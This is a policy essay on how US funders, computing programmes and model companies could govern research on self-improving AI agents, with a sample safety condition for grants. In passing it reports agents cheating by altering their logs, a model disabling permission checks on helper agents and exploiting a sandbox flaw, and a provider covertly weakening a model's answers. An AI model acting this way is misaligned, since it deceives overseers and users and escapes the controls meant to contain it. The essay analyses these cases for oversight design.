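In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress gave NSF's director 24 months to revise the proposal instructions so that applicants would have to include "ethical and societal considerations" where these applied. Under section 10343 of the act (42 U.S.C. 19052), applicants may describe foreseeable risks, including how their research could enable products that cause significant harm, and explain how to reduce them. These include the downstream risks that institutional review boards have to ignore.

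The section has several loopholes. An applicant can simply state that no foreseeable risks are apparent. Guston points out that the considerations "shall factor into award decisions", but the law adds "as deemed necessary by the Director", so a director could give them no weight. After an award begins, NSF only has to encourage researchers to update their account of the risks in annual reports.

NSF's deadline for revising its instructions was 9 August 2024. That year, its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* asked the public which research might cause significant harm and how reviewers should take such risks into account. Replies were due on 13 December, four months after the deadline.

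COGR is an association of more than 220 research universities and related institutions. Its *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024) proposed that NSF identify its higher-risk programmes and require a detailed assessment only for those. Other applicants would sign a standard statement that they had considered the risks and found none significant. COGR also wanted NSF to train reviewers not to penalise ambitious research simply for being risky.

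This approach would suit self-improving agents, which probably come up in only a few computing programmes. If every NSF applicant spent two extra hours on a risk statement, the total would be about 86,000 hours a year, much of it spent by researchers in unrelated fields such as glaciology or medieval trade.

Other respondents disagreed about who should assess the risks. The American Educational Research Association wanted NSF's calls to tell applicants to address ethics and safety explicitly. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, doubted that ordinary merit reviewers would have the expertise and suggested a separate process (Seger, 2024, *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act*). FASEB's doubt is reasonable for self-improving agents, because an excellent judge of machine-learning research can have no experience securing a container.

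NSF seems never to have adopted the requirement. Its current proposal instructions have no section on risks to society, and their only certification about misuse covers the life sciences. NSF drafted a new edition of the instructions in December 2024, but COGR's *Response for Comment Request* (2025), which reviews that draft chapter by chapter, does not mention a societal-risk requirement. NSF then postponed the new edition, according to UMBC's *NSF Policy Notice*. Individual programmes may still ask about risk in their own calls for proposals.

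### What "broader impacts" rewards

NSF judges proposals on intellectual merit, meaning what a project could add to knowledge, and broader impacts, meaning how it could benefit society. Federal law requires NSF to keep both criteria, as the UC Office of the President's *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026) points out.

NSF's impacts criterion covers only good impacts. NSF tells applicants to discuss how their work could help achieve "desired societal outcomes", such as better science education, national security or economic competitiveness, but provides no matching list of harms. Guston cites the philosopher Adam Briggle, who complained that the criterion treats all impacts as positive even though innovation always produces losers as well as winners.

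A proposal for a self-improving agent could do very well on this criterion. The team could promise to train graduate students, help American software companies compete and release the agent's code for other researchers to use. NSF counts better research infrastructure as a benefit, so the release would earn credit. But it would also let anyone run the agent without a sandbox, and the form has no question about that. A reviewer could still raise the problem, but that would depend on who happened to read the proposal.

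Broader impacts also tends to count for less than intellectual merit. *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), a presentation by the National Science Board, which governs NSF, includes a survey in which 61% of NSF staff said they gave more weight to intellectual merit. About a third weighted the two equally. Nearly all (96%) found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only a little over half said the same of broader impacts. The two questions had 204 and 232 responses. If NSF added a question about harm to broader impacts, it would be adding it to the criterion that fewer staff find clear how to assess.

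The Board's December 2025 report on merit review recommends renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits". The new name would be more accurate, but it would make a discussion of harm seem even more out of place. Since federal law uses the present name, Congress may have to act to change it.

Proposals may be getting less scrutiny. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a staff memo of 1 December, changed the review process to cope with a smaller workforce and a backlog from the government shutdown. The minimum number of outside reviews fell from three to two, and panel meetings became optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. Fewer reviewers are less likely to notice a badly designed sandbox.

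### How NSF adds new conditions

NSF can add grant conditions quickly. Its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), also known as NSF 26-200, took effect the day it came out, 8 December 2025, and overrode the existing guide for all later awards. Among other things, it stopped researchers from using NSF money to buy or operate certain foreign drones. It also barred funding for universities that have contracts with a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-backed language and culture centre, according to University of Utah's *NSF Releases Supplement 1 (NSF 26-200) and Supplement 2 (NSF 26-202)*.

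The Confucius Institute rule comes from the same 2022 law as section 10343. NSF could therefore issue a similar notice to carry out section 10343. But adding a question to the proposal form would also require public comment and clearance from the White House budget office.

In June 2026, NSF published a draft that would replace its whole proposal guide. It planned one more 30-day comment period and hoped to issue the final version in early to mid fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 (NSF, 2026).

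The draft does not seem to add anything on AI risk. The University of California's letter, AIBS's *Comments of the American Institute of Biological Sciences* (2026) and Cobb's *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (2026) all discuss the draft in detail, and none mentions a requirement on AI or on general risks to society. None of them covers every change in the 203-page draft, but a new rule of that kind would probably appear in at least one. AIBS and Cobb do describe new wording on dangerous biological research.

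The draft would, however, give NSF more power over awards that have already started. NSF could replace the lead researcher, cut funding or end the award for reasons that include "changes in priorities". NSF can already end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, but AIBS notes that the draft doesn't say whose priorities it means. An administration that disliked research on self-improving agents might use this power to end projects without showing that any were unsafe, and one that wanted faster AI progress could just as easily drop a safety condition.

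The budget office has also proposed government-wide grant rules that could affect NSF awards. The rules would let an agency add conditions to a whole programme after finding "elevated programmatic risk", a term the proposal does not define. The conditions could include site visits and extra approvals, and universities would have 15 days to comply. Under NSF's draft, universities could not challenge the conditions through NSF's dispute process.

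If the final rules keep this power, NSF could use it to impose safety conditions on self-improving agents within weeks, but it could also use it for purposes unrelated to safety. The UC Office of the President therefore wants agencies to publish objective criteria, give written reasons and remove a condition once the problem is resolved. Those safeguards would improve an AI condition too, because researchers are more likely to cooperate with a rule if they know its purpose and when it ends.

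### A sample condition

NSF's dual-use question for life scientists is a useful precedent. A researcher whose project might qualify ticks a box on the cover sheet, and the university certifies that it follows the federal policy on such research. A checkbox is enough because there is already a detailed policy and a university body to review the work. Self-improving agents have no equivalent policy or review body, so the award would have to specify what the university must do.

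Suppose NSF funded a repeat of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment at an American university. The award could include this condition:

> This condition applies to any experiment this award helps fund in which an AI system can run commands, makes lasting changes to its own code, instructions or model weights, tests the results and builds on the changes it keeps. Before the first run, the principal investigator will write a protocol stating what the system may change, which computers and people it can reach, how much it may spend and who can stop it. A safety officer from outside the research group will inspect the set-up and sign the protocol. The scoring program, the records it uses, the spending limit and the stop command will remain outside the system's control. The investigator will get a new signature before changing the underlying model, adding tools or widening network access. The university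 will notify NSF within three working days if the system reaches anything the protocol does not allow or tampers with its scoring. Each annual report will list these incidents, any changes to the protocol and the best system's score on tasks not used to select it. If the university breaks this condition, NSF may halt the experiment without suspending the rest of the award.

The definition has to be fairly narrow. Without the words about testing and building on changes, the condition could cover a chemistry group that uses a commercial coding assistant to tidy its data, because some of these assistants save notes to their own instructions. The words "can run commands" exclude a fixed script that retrains a model on its own answers. This leaves out some research on self-improvement, but a model that cannot act on a computer is much less likely to cause damage during the experiment.

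Clause 2 mentions records because the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that cheated did so by altering its log. A rule protecting only the scoring program would not have prevented that. To comply with clause 2, the team would have to record tool use from outside the agent, for example in the program that runs its container.

Clause 4 could produce too many reports if "tampers" covered every use of a loophole. Ganesan's agents, for example, exploited badly written rules without changing the scoring program. A team could fix such problems itself and describe them in its paper. An agent that alters its own test results is more serious, and the team should report it to NSF promptly.

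The condition does not require the team to withhold its code. COGR argued that predicting what an unknown wrongdoer will do with basic research is an "impossible task" for researchers. A reviewer would have the same difficulty. The first five clauses mostly concern checkable facts.

NSF also generally wants researchers to share their results. Since December 2025, it has required them to publish the data behind a paper when the paper appears, unless they justify an exception in their data management plan. The edition NSF postponed would have set a similar expectation for software. A team that wants to withhold a dangerous component could explain why in the same plan, which NSF receives before it decides whether to fund the project.

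### Who would check compliance?

NSF could not inspect many experiments itself, especially with fewer staff. The university's sponsored-research office could confirm that someone had signed the protocol, but probably could not tell whether the container was secure. Most of the checking would therefore fall to the safety officer, who might hesitate to report a colleague because the officer's own university could lose the funding.

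Random audits would help. The new federal policy on high-risk life-science research already provides for audits. NSF could similarly choose a few agent projects at random each year and pay an outside engineer to examine their protocols and logs. If an experiment had changed a model's weights, the engineer could still retest the agent and check its access.

The university should also certify only what it can know. The UC Office of the President makes this argument about disclosures of foreign ties. A university can certify that it asked its researchers for the information and reviewed their answers, but it cannot guarantee that nobody hid anything. Similarly, it could certify that its safety officer had inspected a sandbox, but it could not guarantee that an agent would never escape. A false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, so a university might sensibly refuse a grant that required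 such a guarantee.

Ending the grant would be a poor penalty for most violations. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers could lose their pay because an investigator skipped a signature, and universities have taken agencies to court over cancelled grants. NSF might therefore be reluctant to enforce the condition at all. Halting only the experiment, as clause 6 allows, would be a more credible threat. For a serious violation, such as hiding an escape, NSF could still use its existing power to end the award.

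Researchers could fairly object to another requirement. In a 2018 survey that AIBS cites, 11,167 lead researchers on federal grants estimated that administrative and related requirements took up 44.3% of their research time. COGR counted 270 new or significantly changed federal requirements between 1991 and 2024. A two-page protocol is a small addition for one team, but many of those 270 requirements probably looked small too. The protocol would be easier to justify if NSF accepted it in place of the safety plan in its call.

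### Work that NSF does not pay for

The sample condition would not have applied to the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which listed no US federal funder. It would also not cover a project as cheap as the Infinity Machine, which a researcher could pay for personally.

Mixed funding is harder to deal with. NSF might pay a student's salary while a company donates the computing time. The words "helps pay for" would cover that experiment, because the student's time is part of its cost. But the investigator could give the agent work to another student on a company fellowship, and NSF might never find out.

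One solution is to apply the condition to the whole university, as the National Institutes of Health already does for genetic research. NSF's Confucius Institute rule also covers the whole institution. NSF also plans to bar senior researchers on its awards from taking posts at, or research support from, organisations on twelve federal lists, even outside the NSF project.

NSF could similarly require any university that accepts its money for self-improving agents to use the same protocol for all such experiments. Such a broad condition might face a constitutional challenge, and a university with only one small NSF grant in this area could turn the money down.

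COGR warns that extra rules could push scientists towards companies, which face fewer of them. This is a real concern in AI, where companies already attract researchers with higher pay and better computers, even without new grant conditions. An NSF safety rule was not the reason the Darwin Gödel Machine's lead author took an internship at Meta. Having to write a short protocol would probably make little difference to such decisions, but waiting months for approval might.

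When a company sponsors a project under a contract, the university's sponsored-research office could add the same safety terms before signing. Gifts often come with fewer terms, and an unfunded project may never reach that office. Only the university's own policy could cover gift-funded and unfunded experiments. A university that had already appointed a safety officer for its NSF awards could extend that officer's duties to these experiments at little extra cost.

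## Could public computing programmes set the rules?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme, gives US researchers and teachers access to supercomputers, cloud services and commercial AI models, whether or not they have an NSF grant. A rule attached to an allocation, which is a grant of free computing time or credits, could therefore cover some experiments that NSF award terms do not.

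### What the 2023 task force proposed

In 2020 Congress told NSF to set up a task force on the idea. Its twelve members published their plan, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. They mainly wanted to help researchers who cannot afford the computers that large companies and wealthy universities use, but they also proposed a fair amount of oversight:

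- An Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people would evaluate how researchers used NAIRR, handle complaints and advise on "AI risks and blind spots".
- The organisation running NAIRR would publish criteria for judging proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- All users would complete training on those subjects before getting access, and repeat it every year.
- Staff would approve projects and the people working on them, monitor users' access and control what data left the system.
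- A public register would list each project's team, methods, data and expected results.

Most of this concerns personal data, so a sandboxed coding agent that uses none would probably pass. The board could have considered self-improvement under "AI risks", but might have met only twice a year. The register would have been more useful, because anyone could have used it to count the self-improving agents NAIRR was supporting.

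### NAIRR in late 2026

NSF launched a smaller pilot in January 2024. In its first two and a half years, it connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF counts more than 25 private partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NAIRR is now becoming permanent, Government Executive (2026) reported.

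The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force had wanted $55–65 million a year for the organisation running NAIRR, although it envisaged a larger role. The duties Bruch lists include building a national portal, coordinating suppliers and training users, but not ethics review. NSF's call for bids asked for a centre that would set NAIRR's operating framework according to federal requirements, so the agency could still add a safety review.

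The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in Congress, would go further. It would write NAIRR into law and require its managers to review applications for ethics, safety and security, and to set up a process for auditing "research conducted using resources of the NAIRR". An audit could catch a team that loosened its sandbox after approval, which a review of the application cannot do. The bill would also reserve a significant share of computing time for projects on subjects such as safety and privacy.

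The bill has moved slowly. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024, Axios (2024) reported. It approved the current version 29 to 0 in June 2026, according to the committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). The committee described the replacement text as making technical changes, so the audit requirement probably survived. At the same meeting, members amended another bill to have CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, assess trends in autonomous AI research. NAIRR's reviewers could use such assessments. AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the Senate version since its introduction on 29 April, and there is no sign that either full chamber has voted.

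### An application from start to finish

Suppose a US team wants NAIRR to support a repeat of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, explain the process:

1. The team writes up to three pages on its scientific goal, the resources and support it needs, and its members' experience.
2. At least two reviewers read the proposal in a roughly monthly round.
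3. A committee with a representative from every supplier matches the selected projects to resources. Teams that want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies.
4. The team hears back within three months and has up to a year to use the allocation.
5. It sends progress reports and a final report, and shares its results openly. NAIRR publishes the project's title, abstract and leader.

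Reviewers apply six criteria: fit with NAIRR's focus areas, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the resources, the team's experience, and the estimate of what it will use. None of the criteria addresses risk. The *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for an early call listed nearly the same six. The closest thing to a risk question is in the section on support, where teams must mention restrictions on their code or data, such as export controls or medical privacy.

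The focus areas have, if anything, become more favourable to self-improving agents. The 2024 list in the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) included research on AI safety. The September 2025 list still included AI security and trust, but it also included automation, autonomy and open-source AI tools. An agent that rewrites itself and has public code would fit the later list well.

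Small requests get less scrutiny. A start-up project, which can last three months, needs only an online form and gets an answer within two weeks. This is a sensible way to ration computing resources, but an agent's danger depends more on what it can access than on the size of its allocation. Even a small allocation could support an agent with open internet access.

### What users agree to

Some of NAIRR's machines also belong to ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on supercomputers. In *Prepare Requests*, ACCESS asks about hardware, hours, storage and methods, and it says reviewers help researchers use the machines efficiently. Users accept ACCESS's acceptable-use policy when they create an account and again every 12 months. The table covers the most relevant parts of the policy's December 2025 version.

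| Part of the policy | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | Sharing accounts; use for financial gain or illegal purposes; trying to get around security controls; work outside the approved project; letting automated processes that the user did not start use the account |
| Required | Protecting passwords; reporting suspected security breaches immediately; following the host centre's instructions |
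| The investigator's responsibility | Confirming each member's identity; making sure members follow the policy and are not under federal research-security bans; removing people who should no longer have access |
| Penalties | Losing access to ACCESS and its machines; a report to the authorities if someone breaks the law |

The policy does not mention autonomous or self-modifying agents. The rule about automated processes comes closest, but a researcher who starts a self-improving agent has arguably also started the later versions it launches. The ban on bypassing security controls protects the controls of ACCESS and its host centres, so an agent would probably not violate it by leaving the team's own container without bypassing those controls, or by altering its own test results.

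The rule against work outside the approved project is more promising. If a team promised in its application that the agent would have no internet access, turning that access on later could already count as a violation, and the host centre could suspend the team's account. Programmes could therefore make such limits enforceable by adding one question about them to the application, without a new policy.

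### The bill for one run

Only teams that need NAIRR's resources would have to answer such a question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. They estimate that 60 test tasks with Claude cost $350, and they list no separate cost for computing time.

The table reconstructs the bill from that price and the number of tests. It counts each self-modification as one more task because the agent received it as one. The paper reports that 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, so about 41 of the 80 went on to the 50-task test. The number of agents in the longest test, six, is a guess chosen to make the total fit.

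| Part of the run | Tasks | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 80 self-modifications | 80 | $467 |
| 10 tests for each of 80 agents | 800 | $4,667 |
| 50 more tests for each of 41 agents | 2,050 | $11,958 |
| 140 more tests for each of 6 agents | 840 | $4,900 |
| Total | 3,770 | $21,992 |

The 10-task and 50-task tests alone come to about $16,600, three-quarters of the reported cost, and that figure does not depend on the guess. The calculation leaves out a few smaller costs, such as running OpenAI's o1 model on the test logs to generate suggested changes.

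Computing time was probably a small expense. The team's computers ran containers and software tests, while the language models ran on the companies' computers. If each task used a rented four-processor machine for an hour at 20 cents, computing time for the whole run would cost about $750, or 3% of the combined bill. Even at three times that price, it would be less than a tenth of the bill.

A rule attached only to processors could therefore miss this kind of experiment, because the team can run its containers on ordinary computers and pay Anthropic for use of the model, which is the expensive part. But NAIRR also offers credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to UCR Research Computing's guide for applicants, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*. A rule attached to those credits would apply wherever the containers ran.

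The sums involved are also realistic for NAIRR. In their presentation, Michael and Middelkoop rate as "excellent" a sample application for $16,000 of OpenAI credits over a year, based on 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. (Tokens are the fragments of text that model companies charge for.) At the prices given, the monthly bill should be $1,375, not the stated $1,335. A similar allocation would pay for most of a Darwin Gödel Machine run.

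Rules set by public computing programmes would be less likely to reach cheaper experiments, because few researchers would write a three-page proposal to save so little money. With o3-mini, 60 Polyglot tasks cost only $5. At that price, the 3,690 tests in the table would cost about $310, plus the cost of using Claude to change the agents.

Processors matter more when an agent retrains its own model. In another sample application, one training run takes about 500 hours on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. Repeating it 100 times would take 50,000 chip-hours, more than most researchers could pay for on their own. Light retraining needs far less, and it is still unclear whether dangerous self-improvement would need very large computers. A rule on processors would also cover a scaffold experiment if the team ran a downloadable model on NAIRR's chips.

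### Britain and Europe

Britain's AI Research Resource offers time on supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU, European countries and private members, does the same with machines such as LUMI in Finland. Both programmes allocate time to particular projects, and the host centres add their own terms of use. EU law directs EuroHPC to focus on civilian applications, which would not restrict a university's coding agent.

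Both programmes mainly supply processors, so a safety condition on their use would suit experiments that change a model's weights better than those that change a scaffold. The University of Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, and its researchers built a self-improving coding agent, but a rule on using Isambard-AI would not have covered that agent because it used commercial models.

### Who would bear the cost?

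NAIRR has practical advantages over ordinary grants. Its research application covers many suppliers, so NSF could reach all of them by changing one form. The computing centres can also stop a job much faster than NSF can end a grant.

A computing centre cannot stop a program on a researcher's laptop that uses NAIRR credits to call Claude. It could ask for the credits to be cancelled, but it would need the university to check the program's container and Anthropic to notice suspicious calls. NAIRR therefore has the least technical control over scaffold experiments, where a rule on credits would be most useful. Anthropic may also attach its own terms to credits it donates.

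Reviewers are also scarce. NAIRR served 900 teams and educators in two and a half years, so its reviewers approved about 30 a month, and they had to read the rejected applications too. A yes-or-no question about self-improving agents would limit the extra work, since only teams that answered yes would need review by a security specialist. But the operations centre's $7 million a year has to cover all its work, which doesn't leave much for security engineers.

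The fairness problem is harder to solve. A wealthy laboratory that dislikes the rule can buy its own computing credits, while a lecturer at a small college may have no other way to run the experiment. NAIRR exists largely to help people like that lecturer, and a slow safety review would widen the gap in access that NAIRR is supposed to close. NSF could reduce the unfairness by requiring the same short protocol for its research grants, many of which go to well-funded laboratories.

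NAIRR could also make it easier to run these experiments safely by offering credits together with a ready-made container that has no internet access, keeps its logs out of the agent's reach and stops when the budget runs out. A small team would save the time it takes to build one, and some researchers who could pay for their own credits might use it for the same reason.

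## Do companies already set rules through computing grants and model access?

A team that pays for its own model access can avoid a NAIRR rule, but it still has to accept the model provider's terms. Those terms apply to every request the agent sends, whether or not a university committee has reviewed the project.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Bristol team's coding agent both depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic could have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment by closing one account, while no ethics committee had the power to stop it. Ordinary business decisions can have a similar effect. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own service in October 2025, so a team can no longer get that model from the company to repeat the experiment exactly. The Mendel Gödel Machine avoided this dependence by using a Qwen model, which anyone can download and run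 without a provider.

### What the terms forbid

The most relevant clause bans customers from using a model to build its competitors. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which included training competing AI models. OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with exceptions for some small classifiers and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. Google had a similar rule for Gemini. Anthropic describes such restrictions as standard across the industry (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

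A team that trained a downloadable model on Claude's answers and released it as a general assistant could easily break this rule. It is less clear whether changing a scaffold would. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a coding agent, and Anthropic sells one too, so on a literal reading the project might have been a "competing product". Anthropic is not known to have objected, but the wording is ambiguous enough that a researcher who wants to be sure has to ask the company.

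The general terms did not ban automated research or self-modifying code as such. Companies sell tools for building agents, and their usage policies mostly treat an agent's actions like any other use of the model. Anthropic's policy, for example, prohibits using an agent to break into someone's computer just as it prohibits asking Claude for help with the break-in. But no provider asks an ordinary customer whether the agent's container has internet access or whether the agent can edit its own scoring program.

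### Free credits and their conditions

Companies have more say over researchers who want free access, because they can choose whom to support. The table shows the main schemes as of 2025, though amounts and topics change with each call for applications.

| Scheme | Who could apply | Favoured work | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers in countries where OpenAI sells access | Responsible use of AI and reducing its risks | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year |
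| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety | Safety and alignment | Credits, in varying amounts |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers at scientific institutions | Mainly biology and medicine | Up to $20,000 in credits over six months |
| Google Cloud research credits | Academics and PhD students | Broad | Up to $5,000 for academics and $1,000 for PhD students |
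| Microsoft Accelerating Foundation Models Research | Academic teams | Alignment, human use of AI, scientific discovery | Credits for models on Microsoft's cloud |
| Nvidia Academic Grant Program | Full-time faculty at universities that train PhD students | Set by each call | Chips or time on them |
| Amazon Research Awards | University faculty | Set by each call | Unrestricted money and cloud credits |

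OpenAI's $1,000 would pay for less than 5% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run on SWE-bench, though it would cover cheaper experiments with o3-mini. Anthropic's science scheme would pay for nearly all of the run, but its focus is biology, not coding agents. A team could improve its chances with Anthropic's safety programme by presenting the experiment as a study of how agents cheat on their tests. That would be a good study, but the company would have influenced the choice of topic.

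Amazon encourages recipients to publish their results and release their code. This suits most computer scientists, but a team that wants to withhold a dangerous part of a self-improving agent should agree on this with Amazon before accepting the money. Applicants to any of these schemes must also describe their plans to a company that may be working on the same problem.

Special access requires more disclosure. Applicants to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme must identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest to their security controls, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Independent researchers can apply only for the "Defense" level. Even ordinary customers who use Anthropic's most capable class of models must let the company keep their traffic for 30 days. Anthropic promises to log any staff access to this data and not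 to train on it. A team whose agent talks to human subjects would still need to tell its IRB about the arrangement.

Access can also end through no fault of the researcher. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it later that month, after a method of bypassing its safeguards led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on 1 July with a new filter. A team halfway through 80 rounds would have had to wait or switch models.

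### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's release also caused a dispute over limits on AI research. The model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety, disclosed that Anthropic would weaken Fable's help with "frontier LLM [large language model] development" without telling the user. The card's examples of such development were building systems for a model's initial large-scale training, coordinating training across many computers, and designing AI chips. According to the original text, reproduced in Willison (2026), the company could alter the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal workings.

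Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also pointed out that developing competing models with Claude already broke its terms. A spokesperson later also cited national security, saying the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up in chips and software.

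Researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, argued that a laboratory worried about self-improving AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said this would stop the frontier from advancing and keep power from concentrating in one company. Anthropic had done the opposite. Howard did not want to slow self-improvement himself, but was judging Anthropic's policy by its stated aim. His argument assumes that the other laboratories are too far behind to advance the frontier themselves if they get access to the best model.

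Other critics cared more about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought the policy strengthened the case that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on research that uses AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

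Anthropic abandoned the secrecy the next day and apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or return a reason for refusal if they came through the programming interface that agents use. The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones could be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

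Anthropic's developer documentation lists "frontier_llm" as a category of refusal, next to "cyber" and "bio". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends the limit as legitimate even if the motive is partly commercial, but calls the original secrecy a serious mistake. That seems about right, because a company can refuse to help its rivals, but customers who pay for its best model need to know when they are not getting it.

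### What a limit does to an experiment

A hidden limit would be particularly bad for research on self-improving agents, because the experiment depends on comparing scores. Suppose an agent tries to add a routine that retrains its own model, and the provider secretly weakens the answers the agent gets while writing the code. The routine fails its tests and the outer program discards it. The researchers conclude that the idea does not work, unaware that the provider had interfered. Ready (2026) made the same complaint about ordinary software in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, arguing that a user could not tell a hidden restriction from a confused model or an impossible problem.

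A visible limit can also distort the results if the team handles it badly. If flagged requests go to an older model automatically, some agents will have run partly on Fable 5 and others only on Opus 4.8. That switch alone could change their scores, just as moving to a newer Claude changed the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. A careful team would leave automatic switching off, record every refusal and report the total.

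Most scaffold experiments will probably not run into the limit. Anthropic's filter targets large-scale training and chip design, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to itself involved neither. An agent that retrains its own model across many chips comes closer to what the filter targets. Ready points out that the boundary is hard to draw because small companies now routinely train their own models.

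Anthropic estimated that the original, hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations would have had a much larger share of their requests affected. If they received nearly all the interventions, the share would have been about 30% if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average. A university group that studies how models are trained could well be among them.

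The group could usually get around the limit by writing its training code with an older Claude, another company's model or a downloadable one. The limit would probably slow the project rather than stop it.

### Evidence that terms deter research

Researchers had complained about company terms long before Fable 5. Shayne Longpre and colleagues did so in their 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Testing whether a model will produce dangerous output usually means asking for that output, which the terms forbid. Researchers therefore risked losing their accounts or even being sued for work that could make the models safer.

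Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue people who did such research in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. To prevent criminals from claiming the same protection, a company could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualified, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

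During that period, the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned his account, then two more that he opened to continue. Cases like this show that companies punish unwelcome testing. It is harder to tell how many academics avoid such testing, because studies that never began are hard to count.

The evidence that safety filters block legitimate science is firmer. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Early on, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

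Since 2024 companies have mostly limited permission to particular people or tests, which is less than Longpre and colleagues wanted. Anthropic began paying invited researchers to find general ways round its safeguards, and outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on a similar search before Fable 5's release. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such reward schemes, published a standard promise of protection for good-faith AI research, but each company decides whether to adopt it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1, vetted users can get looser safeguards through a verification programme for life sciences, and one for cybersecurity is planned. There seems to be no equivalent for research on AI itself.

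A safe harbour would help some groups that study self-improving agents. To test whether an agent will break out of its container, a team might deliberately leave a weakness in the container. If the agent exploited it, the provider's filter would detect a model attacking a computer and could block the request or flag the account, even though the researchers owned the computer and had set up the experiment to observe such an attack.

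### Informed supervisors with a stake in the result

Supporters of company control can say that providers know more about their models than any university committee. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases of the model launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached. A laboratory running one experiment might never see either problem, and a committee that had approved the sandbox would not know to ask about them.

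Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic reversed its policy on hidden limits within two days, while NSF is apparently more than two years late in issuing the risk requirement that Congress ordered. If an agent starts attacking strangers' computers at night, its model provider can cut it off in seconds.

But a provider sees only the requests, so it can't tell whether the team has protected its scoring program or whether anyone is available to stop the run. Anthropic's limit on frontier research does not depend on either safeguard. The filter could therefore flag a well-protected university experiment on training methods and let through a careless scaffold experiment with open internet access.

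The conflict of interest is harder to avoid. In November 2026, in a video for prospective investors that Willison transcribed, Anthropic predicted that Claude would discover ways to train models more efficiently "entirely by itself". The company expects this to strengthen an advantage that rivals find hard to copy. It restricts some outsiders' use of Claude for frontier AI research while telling investors how much it expects to gain from doing such research itself. Its safety concern may be sincere, but outsiders cannot easily separate it from the company's commercial interest.

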